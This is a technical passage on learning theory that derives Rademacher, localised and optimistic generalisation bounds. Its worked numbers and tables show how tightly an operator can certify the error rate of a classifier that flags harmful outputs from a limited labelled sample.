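To see why this quantity limits the population error, let Φ(S) be the largest value of err(h, P) − êrr(h, S) over all h in the class, so that any bound on Φ(S) also bounds this difference for every candidate. Replacing one of the n examples changes Φ(S) by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to functions with this property, so Φ(S) exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. Symmetrisation bounds the mean in four steps.

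1. Imagine a second sample S′ of n fresh examples, which nobody has to collect. The population error err(h, P) is the average of êrr(h, S′). Since the largest value of an average is at most the average of the largest values, the mean of Φ(S) is at most the mean of sup (êrr(h, S′) − êrr(h, S)).

2. The i-th examples of S and S′ come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes no averages. A swap reverses the sign of the i-th term in the difference. One can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ without changing the mean.

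3. The largest value of a sum is at most the sum of the largest values. Splitting the expression into a part for S and a part for S′ gives two equal terms, each the Rademacher complexity of the class of error indicators. The mean of Φ(S) is thus at most twice that complexity.

4. With labels also coded as ±1, the error indicator equals (1 − y·h(x))/2. The constant 1/2 contributes nothing on average, and a random sign multiplied by −y is still a random sign. The error indicators therefore have exactly half the complexity of H, which cancels the factor of two.

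With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H then satisfies

err(h, P) ≤ êrr(h, S) + Rₙ(H) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For a finite class, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity. If A is a finite set of vectors of Euclidean length at most r, the average over the random signs σᵢ of the largest (1/n) · Σ σᵢaᵢ is at most r · √(2 ln|A|)/n. The proof exponentiates the largest sum, replaces the result with the total of the exponentials for all members of A, and bounds each member's average separately, much as the union bound does. A vector of n verdicts coded as ±1 has Euclidean length √n, so 1,000 candidates on 2,000 examples have a complexity of at most √(2 ln(1,000)/2,000), or about 0.083. This means that the best candidate matches, on average, at most about 54% of 2,000 coin tosses.

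That adds 8.3 points to the 2.7 for confidence, for a margin of 11.0 points. Applying Massart's lemma directly to the error indicators also gives 8.3 points, but the bound then doubles it, so the margin is valid but looser, at 19.4. Both are worse than the union bound's 5.0, so an operator who knows only the number of candidates should use that instead.

The Rademacher bound can be tighter when the candidates classify most outputs the same way. Suppose the operator considers 1,000 thresholds within a narrow range that contains the scores of only 1% of outputs, so that every threshold classifies the other 99% identically. The Rademacher complexity is then about 0.003, and the margin is 3.0 points.

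| Class, with n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05 | Margin over the empirical error, in points |
|---|---|
| One fixed monitor (Hoeffding) | 2.7 |
| 1,000 candidates, union bound | 5.0 |
| 1,000 candidates, Massart's lemma | 11.0 |
| 1,000 thresholds within 1% of outputs, Rademacher complexity | 3.0 |
| All thresholds, growth function | 11.5 |
| All thresholds, Rademacher complexity | 6.3 |
| Any class of VC dimension 50 | 51.2 |

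Rₙ(H) depends on P, which is usually unknown. Mohri gives a version that uses R̂(H), computed from the sample, but its confidence term is 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which comes to 9.1 points here. The monitor's operator can avoid most of this added margin. As step 4 showed, the complexity doesn't depend on the labels, so the operator can estimate Rₙ(H) by running the candidates on large numbers of unlabelled outputs from the log. This requires finding the candidate that best fits each draw of the signs, which is easy with a list of 1,000 but typically intractable for richer classes.

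### Why the penalty stays at order 1/√n

Suppose two members of H disagree on a fraction a of all inputs. For any draw of the signs, the operator could choose whichever of the two fits better, so the complexity is at least about √(2a/(πn)). If one monitor in the class flags everything and another flags nothing, then a = 1 and the complexity is at least 0.018 at n = 2,000. Reducing that contribution to 0.1 percentage points would take about 640,000 labels. By contrast, the union bound can certify an error rate of 0.1% for the winner of 1,000 candidates with about 9,900 labels, if the winner makes no errors on them.

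A global measure counts those two monitors even though nobody would deploy either. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, identify this as the flaw of global averages. A learning algorithm will probably choose from the small part of the class with low error, but the penalty reflects the whole class. Their remedy is localisation, which measures only that part. The confidence term is also of order 1/√n, because McDiarmid's inequality as used here does not account for how little a good classifier's errors vary.

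### Large neural networks

For large neural networks, the penalty is usually too large for the certificate to be useful. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10 after replacing the true labels with random ones. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same architecture reached up to 89% on test images.

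A class that can match any random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so the bound is vacuous. Tighter constants alone would not fix this, because Rademacher complexity does not depend on the labels. A network trained on true labels therefore gets the same penalty as one that memorised random labels, which needs a penalty that large because its training error is far below its error on new data.

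Restricting the size of the weights shrinks the class, but *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that weight norms typically grow as networks get larger, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) still finds bounds of this type too loose. Another approach counts only the networks that the training algorithm is likely to produce, which *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls algorithm-dependent uniform convergence. This can help, but *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs classification tasks on which uniform convergence provably fails.

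A monitor can still have a certificate even if it is a large network. The certificate depends on how many options the operator had when using the labelled sample. If the developer trained the weights on other data and the operator used the 2,000 labels only to choose among 1,000 prompts, the class has 1,000 members, however many parameters the network has. If the operator fine-tuned all the weights on those labels, the class contains every network that fine-tuning could have produced.

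### What no method can avoid

Better proofs can reduce the constants, but not the √n rate in general. Mohri presents a lower bound from Anthony and Bartlett for any class of VC dimension d > 1. Whatever the learning algorithm, there is a distribution P for which, with probability at least 1/64, the chosen classifier's population error exceeds that of the best in the class by more than

√(d / (320n))

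The difficulty is telling apart candidates that both err often. Their error counts vary a lot by chance, and halving the difference between their error rates roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. This also limits uniform bounds. If every classifier's empirical error were within ε of its population error, the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample would have a population error within 2ε of the best. At high enough confidence, an ε that holds for every P therefore cannot shrink faster than √(d/n).

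If some classifier in the class makes no errors, the corresponding lower bound is (d − 1)/(32n), exceeded with probability at least 1/100 for some P. For d = 50 and n = 2,000, this bound is 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the previous one. The smaller bound shrinks as 1/n, so it does not rule out a much faster rate when the best classifier rarely errs.

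## Why does a low empirical error allow a faster rate?

When a fixed monitor makes few or no errors on a sample of n labelled examples, the gap between its true error rate and its error rate on the sample shrinks roughly as 1/n, because the variance of an error indicator is at most its mean. The union bound extends this faster rate to a finite list of monitors.

Infinite classes need another argument, because the complexity and confidence terms of the Rademacher bound are both of order 1/√n, however few errors the chosen classifier makes. Localisation reduces both terms by applying a variance-sensitive bound only to the classifiers that could still be chosen.

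### A uniform bound that uses the variance

For a classifier h, let the error indicator f equal 1 on examples that h misclassifies and 0 on the rest. Its mean under P, written Pf, is err(h, P), and its mean on the sample, written Pₙf, is êrr(h, S). F is the class of these functions, Rₙ(F) is its Rademacher complexity averaged over samples, and L is again ln(1/δ)/n.

Suppose that every f in F has a variance of at most r. Theorem 2.1 of Bartlett and colleagues then gives the following bound for any α > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

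Pf ≤ Pₙf + 2(1 + α) · Rₙ(F) + √(2rL) + (1/3 + 1/α) · L

The proof rests on an inequality of Talagrand's for the largest deviation over a class. Let Z be the largest value of Pf − Pₙf. In Bousquet's version of the inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Z ≤ E[Z] + √(2L · (r + 2E[Z])) + L/3

Symmetrisation bounds E[Z] by 2Rₙ(F). The α comes from splitting the square root into √(2rL) and 2√(L · E[Z]) and bounding the second term by αE[Z] + L/α. If F has only one member, its complexity is zero, so α can be as large as we like, which leaves √(2rL) + L/3, the bound Bennett's inequality gives for a single function.

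The confidence term √(2rL) grows with the variance r. With 2,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the term is 2.7 percentage points when r is 1/4, the same as Hoeffding's margin for one fixed monitor. If every classifier in the class has an error rate of at most 1%, the term falls to 0.55 points.

Applying the theorem to the whole class gains nothing, because a single classifier with a 50% error rate brings r up to 1/4. The operator has to exclude the bad classifiers first, but does not know which ones they are.

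### Narrowing the class in rounds

One way to remove them is to use a weak bound to get a stronger one. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates and 2,000 outputs, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of the whole list by 0.083. If one candidate makes no errors on those outputs, its population error is therefore at most about 8.3%, ignoring confidence terms and constant factors. Candidates with higher error rates are now irrelevant, so only the complexity of the rest needs to be measured.

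Consider the candidates that err on at most a fraction r of the sample. Each one's list of n error indicators contains at most rn ones, so its Euclidean length is at most √(rn), not √n. With N for the number of candidates, Massart's lemma bounds their complexity by

ψ(r) = √(2r · ln N / n)

Selecting candidates by population error instead changes the constants but not the form. At r = 0.083 the formula gives 0.024, so the winner's error is at most about 2.4%. Putting 0.024 back into the formula gives 1.3%, and further rounds give 0.94% and 0.81%. The sequence stops falling at the fixed point r*, where ψ(r*) = r*. Solving the equation gives

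r* = 2 ln N / n ≈ 0.007

This is the square of the global complexity of 0.083. The same relation holds whenever the local complexity is proportional to √r, and it turns a penalty of order 1/√n into one of order 1/n.

Koltchinskii and Panchenko published a rigorous version of this procedure in 2000. As Bartlett and colleagues describe it, each round computes a local complexity from the data and uses the result as the next radius. Every round must succeed, so the failure probability grows with the number of rounds, but that number only has to grow like log₂ log₂ n. The main restriction was that the class had to contain a function with zero population error. A later paper by Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko removed both the rounds and this restriction.

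Localisation is unnecessary for a finite list, because the union bound already gives a limit of ln(N/δ)/n for a candidate without errors, which has the same form and a smaller constant. But the fixed-point argument also works for infinite classes, because it requires only some bound on the local complexity.

### Conditions for a fixed point

The general theory replaces error indicators with any bounded functions and states what the argument used. First, the variance has to shrink with the mean. There must be a measure of size T(f) and a constant B with

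Var[f] ≤ T(f) ≤ B · Pf

For error indicators, T(f) can be the mean of f², with B = 1. The same choice works for graded scores between 0 and 1, because the square of such a score is never larger than the score.

Second, ψ(r) must be sub-root, which means that it is non-negative, it never decreases as r grows, and ψ(r)/√r never increases. Quadrupling the radius r can therefore at most double ψ. Unless it is zero everywhere, a sub-root function has exactly one positive fixed point r*. The function is greater than r when 0 < r < r* and less than r when r > r*, so applying ψ repeatedly from any starting value above r* gives values that decrease to r*.

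The exact local complexity of a list of candidates is usually not sub-root, because it can jump when the radius grows enough to admit another candidate. Bartlett and colleagues smooth out the jumps with the star-hull, which Mendelson had introduced. The star-hull contains every αf with f in F and α between 0 and 1. Most of these functions are not the error indicators of any classifier and are used only in the proof.

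The star-hull works because it contains scaled-down copies of each function. Multiplying the function that best matches the random signs at radius r₂ by √(r₁/r₂), for a smaller radius r₁, scales its size T by r₁/r₂, so the scaled function fits within r₁. Its match with the signs is scaled only by √(r₁/r₂). The complexity at r₁ is therefore at least √(r₁/r₂) times the complexity at r₂, which is the sub-root property. For the 1,000 candidates, using the star-hull barely increases the complexity bound. The best multiple of each candidate is either zero or the largest that fits, so Massart's lemma has to cover 1,001 vectors instead of 1,000.

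### The localised bound and its proof

Theorem 3.3 of Bartlett and colleagues puts these pieces together. Let ψ be a sub-root function that is at least B times the complexity of the functions in the star-hull with T(f) ≤ r, for every r from r* upwards. Then for any K > 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every error indicator in the class satisfies

err(h, P) ≤ K/(K − 1) · êrr(h, S) + 6K · r* + (11 + 5K) · L

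Here B = 1. A version without the star-hull needs only a sub-root bound on the local complexity of F itself, but its constants are 704 and 26 instead of 6 and 5. The proof of that version shows most clearly how localisation works.

The first step gives every function a small variance. It fixes a radius r of at least r*, then leaves f unchanged if T(f) is at most r, divides it by 4 if T(f) is between r and 4r, by 16 if T(f) is between 4r and 16r, and so on. Dividing a function by 4 divides its variance by 16, so every rescaled function has a variance of at most r. Theorem 2.1 now applies to the whole rescaled class, including the bad classifiers.

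The next step, peeling, bounds the complexity of the rescaled class slice by slice. Slice j, for j = 0, 1, 2, and so on, contains the functions with T(f) between 4^j · r and 4^(j+1) · r. By the sub-root property, its complexity before rescaling is at most 2^(j+1) · ψ(r)/B. Rescaling divides this by at least 4^j, which leaves at most 2 · 2^(−j) · ψ(r)/B. The slices together contribute at most 4ψ(r)/B, however many there are, and the functions that were already small contribute at most ψ(r)/B. The total is therefore at most 5ψ(r)/B, which is five times the bound for the good classifiers alone.

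The sub-root property also gives ψ(r) ≤ √(r · r*) for every r above r*. Let V be the largest deviation in the rescaled class. Theorem 2.1 bounds V by a multiple of √r plus a small constant. Since r grows faster than √r, we can make V at most r/(4BK) by choosing an r of the order of r* plus the confidence terms.

The last step undoes the rescaling. If f was not rescaled, Pf exceeds Pₙf by at most r/(4BK), which becomes the additive penalty. If f was divided by 4^k, multiplying back gives Pf ≤ Pₙf + 4^k · V. The factor 4^k is less than 4T(f)/r, which is at most 4B · Pf/r, so the deviation is at most Pf/K. Moving that term to the left-hand side gives Pf ≤ K/(K − 1) · Pₙf. A bad classifier's error rate may therefore exceed its empirical error by a lot, but by no more than a fixed fraction of the error rate itself.

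With the star-hull, the proof needs only one slice. It divides each function with T(f) above r by T(f)/r, which brings the function's size below r, so every rescaled function belongs to the local star-hull. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) still uses this rescaling. It expresses the fixed point as a critical radius, at which the local complexity is at most the radius squared. Its radius measures the size of a function before squaring, so the squared critical radius corresponds to r*.

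The factor K/(K − 1) might seem to spoil the bound, because it multiplies the empirical error by more than 1. A large K brings the factor close to 1 but increases the penalty. Write s for 6r* + 5L. The right-hand side of the theorem is smallest at K = 1 + √(êrr/s), where it equals

êrr + 2√(êrr · s) + s + 11L

Up to constants, and with the confidence terms absorbed into r*, this bound is êrr + √(êrr · r*) + r*. It has the same form as the bound for one fixed monitor, θ̂ + √(2θ̂L) + 2L. The operator must choose K before seeing the errors, but can allow for ten values of K by giving each a tenth of δ.

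For a class of VC dimension d, Corollary 3.7 replaces r* with a constant times

d · ln(n/d) / n

A finite set of about (1/ε)^d functions, up to constants in the exponent, can approximate every classifier in the class to within ε. So d · ln(1/r) replaces the ln N used for a finite list, and the same argument gives a fixed point of order (d/n) · ln(n/d). For d = 50, this expression is 0.092 at n = 2,000 and 0.0021 at n = 200,000, about 44 times smaller. Its square root, which is the usual global rate, falls only from 0.30 to 0.046. These figures omit the constant factors, which largely determine whether an operator with 2,000 labels gets a useful certificate.

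### When even the best classifier errs

A low empirical error is possible only if some classifier in the class has a low error rate. Let err* be the lowest population error in the class, and let ĥ be the classifier with the fewest errors on the sample. Theorem 5.2 of Bartlett and colleagues says that, for some constant c, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

err(ĥ, P) ≤ err* + c · (√(err* · r*) + r*)

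The proof compares ĥ with the best classifier in the class. Because the best classifier is fixed before the sample is drawn, Bernstein's inequality implies that its empirical error is close to err*. By definition, ĥ makes no more errors on the sample than the best classifier does. Theorem 3.3 then converts the empirical error of ĥ into a population error, with K chosen to balance the terms.

The table gives the bracketed term for 1,000 candidates, with r* = 2 ln N/n. It shows how the rate changes, but it is not a certificate because it leaves out c.

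| Best error in the class | n = 2,000, in points | n = 8,000, in points | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 1.52 | 0.59 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 1.49 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.95 | 2.80 | 2.1 |

Quadrupling the number of labels divides the penalty by four if the class contains a perfect classifier, but by little more than two if the best classifier errs on a tenth of outputs. The rate changes where err* is about as large as r*. Because r* falls as n grows, the penalty for any class whose best error is above zero eventually shrinks at the 1/√n rate.

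Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the theorem may not improve much on earlier results. Lugosi and Wegkamp had already measured complexity near the empirically best classifier, but their neighbourhood included every function whose empirical error was at most 16 times that classifier's. If the best classifier errs on 1% of outputs, that neighbourhood includes classifiers that err on 16%, however large the sample. Without further assumptions about P or the class, no other choice of neighbourhood would improve the rate, because 1/√n is already optimal when err* is not small.

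### Low noise, a second source of fast rates

There is a way to get a fast rate even when err* is large, but it applies to a different quantity. The excess error of h is err(h, P) − err*, the amount by which h is worse than the best classifier h* in the class. Let f* be the error indicator of h*. The difference f − f* is zero wherever h and h* agree, and +1 or −1 wherever they disagree. Its mean is the excess error, and its mean square is the probability that h and h* disagree. The Bernstein condition requires

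Pr[h(x) ≠ h*(x)] ≤ B · (err(h, P) − err*)

for every h in the class. A classifier that is nearly as good as h* must then agree with it on nearly all inputs. Most of their errors are the same and cancel in the comparison, so the variance of the difference is small even when both error rates are large. Massart used a condition of this type in 2000 to obtain fixed-point bounds on the excess error, although his bounds involved quantities that nobody could compute from the data.

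The Bernstein condition can follow from clear majorities among reviewers who disagree about some outputs. Let η(x) be the probability that output x gets the label "harmful". The best possible monitor flags x when η(x) is above 1/2, and any monitor that disagrees with it on x has a probability of error there that is higher by |2η(x) − 1|. If this margin is at least m for every output, and the class contains the best possible monitor, the Bernstein condition holds with B = 1/m. *Rejoinder* (Koltchinskii, 2006) gives a local complexity of order V/(nm) for this case, where V is the VC dimension. Learning is therefore faster when reviewers have a clear majority on every output than when they split evenly on some.

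Mammen and Tsybakov allowed some outputs to be close to an even split, as long as there are few. The excess error in the condition is then raised to a power κ between 0 and 1. Ignoring logarithms, the excess error e of the learned classifier satisfies roughly e ≤ √(d · e^κ / n), so e is at most about (d/n)^(1/(2 − κ)). This is the slow rate √(d/n) at κ = 0 and d/n at κ = 1. The condition also does not have to hold exactly. *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* (2026), which studies a method of training generative models, proves a localised bound where the variance may exceed B times the excess loss by a fixed residual. The residual adds a proportional amount to the final bound.

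Without such a condition, the excess loss from choosing from a list can shrink slowly as the sample grows. Koltchinskii's *Rejoinder* constructs N candidates whose losses on each example are, in effect, independent fair coin tosses, except that one candidate's average loss is lower by ¼√(ln N/n). For 1,000 candidates and 2,000 examples, this difference is about 1.5 points. The lowest sample loss among the other 999 is typically about 3.6 points below their true average, so the candidate with the lowest sample loss is usually not the best one. The excess loss is then of order √(ln N/n), and no sharper analysis of this selection rule can reduce it.

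Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, develops the theory for excess error from the start. He considers the set of functions whose excess is at most some radius, and measures the set's diameter and the largest deviation within it. Together these bound the excess of the function with the lowest empirical error, and that bound defines a smaller set. Repeating this leads to a fixed point, as with the 1,000 candidates, but the neighbourhood now surrounds the best function instead of zero. If several very different functions are equally good, the diameter stops shrinking and the bound is no longer tight.

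These bounds also help in choosing between classes. An oracle inequality says that a procedure does nearly as well as someone who knew in advance which class to use. Suppose that the operator has a nested series of classes, such as monitors with one, two or three adjustable features. For each class, the operator adds four times its excess-error bound to its lowest empirical error, and picks the class with the smallest total. The *Rejoinder* proves that, if the bounds hold and do not decrease along the series, the resulting excess error is at most the minimum, over all classes, of

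(best error in that class − best error overall) + 9 · (excess-error bound for that class)

Blanchard and Massart objected that the constants in such penalties are too large for practical use, and compared the penalties with testing the options on held-out data. Koltchinskii accepted that held-out testing might do as well or better in practice. He defended local complexities because they explain how performance depends on the structure of the models, which held-out testing does not.

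An operator who needs a certificate benefits much less from low noise than from a low error rate. The Bernstein condition reduces the variance of a comparison between two monitors, but a certificate bounds the error rate of a single monitor. Suppose that 80% of reviewers agree on every output and each recorded label comes from one reviewer. The margin m is then 0.6, and the operator may find a nearly optimal monitor quickly, but even the best monitor disagrees with 20% of the recorded labels. For a monitor with that error rate, fixed in advance, 2,000 labels leave an uncertainty of about 1.5 points at 95% confidence, and four times as many labels only halve it.

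### Optimistic rates for smooth losses

Many classifiers compute a score, and training minimises a graded loss on that score. Some useful classes of these classifiers have no finite dimension, such as linear predictors restricted only in the size of their weights. Their global complexity is typically √(R/n), where R depends on the size of the weights and inputs. The standard bound on excess loss multiplies this complexity by the steepest slope of the loss, so the bound shrinks as 1/√n even if some predictor has zero loss.

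*Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) improves on this when the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most H. A smooth non-negative loss φ has a slope of at most √(4Hφ). If it were steeper, it would fall below zero before it could level off. The loss is therefore nearly flat where it is small, so differences between the scores of low-loss predictors hardly affect it.

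Replacing the steepest slope in the standard bound with √(4Hφ) gives the idea of the proof. To make it rigorous, Srebro and colleagues show that the complexity of the predictors with empirical loss at most r is at most proportional to √(Hr) times the global complexity, apart from logarithms. The fixed point is then about H times the square of the global complexity. If ℓ* is the lowest expected loss in the class, the predictor with the lowest empirical loss has an expected loss of at most about

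ℓ* + √(ℓ* · HR/n) + HR/n

again up to constants and logarithms. They call this an optimistic rate, a name they took from lecture notes by Panchenko. It behaves like 1/n as long as one asks for an excess loss that is not much smaller than ℓ* itself.

The faster rate here requires a smooth loss. Srebro and colleagues show this with the absolute loss |score − target|, which has a sharp corner at zero. In their example, each input is one of 2n directions, and each direction has a target of either +1/√n or −1/√n. A sample of n examples reveals at most half of the signs, and the learner has to guess the rest. The expected loss is therefore at least 1/(2√n), or 1.1 points at n = 2,000, even though a perfect predictor exists. With the squared loss, a learner who predicted zero in the unseen directions would have an expected loss of only about 1/(2n).

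The error indicator is not smooth, since it jumps from 0 to 1. A certificate can still use this result through a smooth loss that is never smaller than the indicator, such as the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y · score)² with labels coded as ±1. An upper bound on the mean of this loss also bounds the error rate, but it may be loose because the loss also penalises correct answers when y · score is below 1.

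### Later improvements

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, illustrate the case for optimistic rates with a class whose best member errs once in a trillion examples. At any practical sample size, nobody could tell it from a class with a perfect member, yet the standard worst-case bound gives it the same penalty as a class whose best member errs a third of the time. For two labels, the best possible excess error at a fixed err* is now known up to constants:

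√(err* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

Picking the classifier with the fewest errors does not quite achieve this. In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) prove that this rule, and any other that must output a member of the class, can be worse by a factor of √(ln(1/err*)). When err* is 0.1%, this factor is about 2.6. They also construct a learner that avoids this factor for nearly all values of err*, and Li and colleagues describe later work that closed the remaining gap.

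Li and colleagues extend the result to more than two labels, as in a monitor that sorts outputs into several kinds of harm. The term with err* then depends on one dimension of the class, and the term of order 1/n depends on another. Their rate matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, and they have checked their main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

These rates describe how well a learner can do, but they depend on err*, which is unknown, so an operator cannot compute a limit from them. A certificate must be computed from the observed errors, and a uniform certificate must also hold for every classifier in the class at once. For a uniform certificate, the logarithm in d · ln(n/d)/n can be unavoidable. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, study classifiers that divide the input space with a flat boundary. In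 two or more dimensions, they construct distributions for which, with at least a fixed positive probability, some such classifier makes no errors on the sample but has a population error of at least a constant times d · ln(n/d)/n.

The logarithm disappears in one special case, where the boundary is a line through the origin of a plane and some such line classifies every input correctly. Any other line is a clockwise or anticlockwise rotation of the correct one, and in either direction a larger rotation misclassifies every input that a smaller one does. For each direction, we therefore only need to check the smallest rotation whose error reaches a given level. If the sample contains an input that this rotation misclassifies, that input also rules out all larger rotations. These two checks cover the infinite class, so every line without errors on the sample has a population error of at most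 ln(2/δ)/n. With 2,000 labels this limit is 0.18%, compared with 0.15% for a single classifier fixed in advance.

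## When does a bound computed from the data beat a uniform bound?

An operator cannot compute the localised bound directly, because its penalty r* depends on the unknown distribution P. VC bounds avoid this problem by assuming the worst possible P. Bartlett and colleagues instead estimate r* from the same labelled sample that gives the error counts. Their bound keeps the fast rate, but with its published constants it beats a simple uniform bound only when the sample is very large and almost free of errors.

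### From r* to an empirical fixed point

P enters the local complexity in two places. It determines which functions are small enough to include (those with Pf² ≤ r), and the complexity is an average over all the samples that P might produce. Theorem 4.1 of Bartlett and colleagues replaces both with quantities from the one sample at hand. It includes the functions with Pₙf² ≤ 2r and averages only over the random signs. For error indicators, with R̂ for the empirical Rademacher complexity, the new function is

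ψ̂(r) = 20 · R̂{f in the star-hull with Pₙf² ≤ 2r} + 31x/n

Write r̂* for the fixed point of ψ̂. For any K > 1, with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−x), every classifier in the class satisfies

err(h, P) ≤ K/(K − 1) · êrr(h, S) + 6K · r̂* + (11 + 5K) · x/n

The proof has three steps, each of which fails with probability at most e^(−x).

1. Every function with Pf² ≤ r also has Pₙf² ≤ 2r, so the empirical set leaves out nothing that the population set contains. This requires r to be at least 10 times the local complexity plus 11x/n.

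2. The complexity averaged over samples is at most twice the complexity on this sample, plus 2x/n. The factor of 10 thus becomes 20, and the constant 11 becomes 31.

3. The localised bound with the true r* holds.

The first two steps have to succeed at only one radius, which depends on P but not on the sample. The operator can therefore evaluate ψ̂ at as many radii as necessary without dividing δ among them, unlike in Koltchinskii and Panchenko's method.

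Theorem 4.2 compares the two fixed points. If r* is at least 26x/n, then with probability at least 1 − 4e^(−x)

r* ≤ r̂* ≤ 3,969 · r*

The empirical fixed point therefore shrinks at the same rate as the true one. The factor of 3,969 is a worst case that Bartlett and colleagues did not try to reduce, and it does not appear in the certificate. But r̂* can still be hundreds of times larger than r*, because solving for a fixed point squares the constants. When the local complexity is proportional to √r, multiplying it by 20 multiplies the fixed point by 400, and doubling the radius then doubles the fixed point. For N candidates, Massart's lemma gives an r̂* of about 1,600 ln N/n, compared with 2 ln N/n in the idealised calculation.

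### How to compute it

To find the fixed point r̂*, the operator starts at r = 1 and applies ψ̂ repeatedly. Lemma 6.1 of Bartlett and colleagues shows that each round at least halves the logarithm of the ratio between the current value and r̂*. If r̂* is 0.007, nine rounds bring the value within 1% of it. Every value along the way is at least r̂*, so the operator can stop early and still have a valid certificate.

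ψ̂ is easy to compute for a list of 1,000 candidates. For each draw of the signs, a computer multiplies each candidate's error indicators by the signs and averages the products over the sample. If the candidate's empirical error êrr exceeds 2r, it multiplies that average by √(2r/êrr). It then keeps the largest value across the candidates, or zero if all are negative. The complexity is the mean of these values over many draws. With 2,000 labels, each draw takes about two million additions.

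For an infinite class, computing the complexity requires searching for the classifier that best matches a set of random labels while getting at most a fraction b of the true labels wrong. The complexity of the classifiers within this limit is 1/2 minus their lowest error rate on the random labels, averaged over draws of those labels.

Theorem 6.3 replaces the limit with a penalty of μ for each error on a true label. Every example then has a random label with weight 1 and a true label with weight μ. If the two agree, the example has weight 1 + μ. If they disagree, the example takes the heavier label, with weight |1 − μ|. The problem becomes ordinary training on weighted examples, repeated for many draws of the signs and several values of μ. Using the penalty can only raise the estimate of the complexity, so it is safe for a certificate. For the star-hull, the published formula averages over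 the signs before it picks the worst scaling factor, which can understate the complexity. Picking the worst factor for each draw and then averaging is safer.

The hard step in computing a Rademacher complexity is finding the classifier with the fewest weighted errors, which is NP-hard for linear classifiers in many dimensions. Practical training methods usually find a good classifier rather than the best one. That does little harm for learning, but here it underestimates the complexity and may produce a false certificate. Leboeuf and colleagues cite the difficulty of computing Rademacher complexities as one reason to work on bounds that do not need them.

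Kernel classes avoid the search. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the class consists of weighted sums of such similarities, up to a fixed overall size. The operator computes the n-by-n Gram matrix with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n and its eigenvalues λ̂₁ ≥ λ̂₂ ≥ …. The local complexity at radius r is then at most

√((2/n) · Σ min(r, λ̂ᵢ))

and the fixed point is at most a constant times the smallest value, over h from 0 to n, of

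h/n + √((1/n) · Σ (i > h) λ̂ᵢ)

Each of the first h directions adds 1/n to the expression, as a free parameter would, and the remaining directions contribute only through their eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and n is 2,000. The expression is 0.022 at h = 0, which is the global rate, and its minimum is 0.0054, at h = 8. A laptop can find the eigenvalues for 2,000 examples quickly, but for 100,000 examples the matrix has ten billion entries and needs 80 gigabytes in double precision.

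The kernel result applies to losses such as the squared error, and it bounds the excess loss over the best function in the class. Bartlett and colleagues do not give its constant, but they do give constants for the more general result behind it, Theorem 5.4, which localises around the function with the lowest empirical loss. For the squared loss with prediction errors of at most 1, these constants make the 95% limit on the excess loss at least about 383,000/n. Most of this comes from a factor of 705, which they say could have been 7 without a limitation of their proof.

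### Rates against constants

The localised bound needs enough labels for its faster rate to outweigh its constants. The most favourable case is a class with a single classifier that makes no errors on the sample. The class then has zero complexity, so only the constants remain. At 95% confidence, setting 3e^(−x) = 0.05 gives x = ln 60, or about 4.09.

Corollary 5.1 of Bartlett and colleagues applies Theorem 4.1 to classification and other bounded losses. It uses 13x/n in ψ̂ where Theorem 4.1 requires 31x/n, and does not derive the smaller constant. The limit on the error rate is (83K + 11) · x/n with 13x/n and (191K + 11) · x/n with 31x/n. The table compares both limits with Hoeffding's margin for one fixed classifier, √(ln 20/(2n)), or about 1.22/√n.

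| Constant in ψ̂ | K | Limit with no errors | Limit at n = 2,000 | Below Hoeffding's margin from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13x/n | near 1 | 385/n | 19.2% | 99,000 labels |
| 13x/n | 2 | 725/n | 36.2% | 351,000 labels |
| 31x/n | near 1 | 827/n | 41.4% | 457,000 labels |
| 31x/n | 2 | 1,609/n | 80.5% | 1.73 million labels |

At n = 2,000, Hoeffding's margin is 2.7%, and the exact binomial limit when the classifier makes no errors is 0.15%. Even the smallest limit in the table is nearly 130 times the binomial limit.

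The comparison gets worse when the classifier makes errors, because a K near 1 multiplies the empirical error by a huge factor. With the best K for each error rate, the version with 13x/n becomes

êrr + 2√(83x · êrr/n) + 94x/n

Both the middle term and Hoeffding's margin shrink as 1/√n, so more labels do not change which is larger. The middle term is smaller only if the empirical error is below about 0.11%. The monitor in the running example errs on 0.9% of outputs, so this bound would never give it a tighter certificate than Hoeffding's. The corresponding formula for a fixed classifier, θ̂ + √(2θ̂L) + 2L, is tighter than Hoeffding's bound with enough labels if the observed error rate is below 25%.

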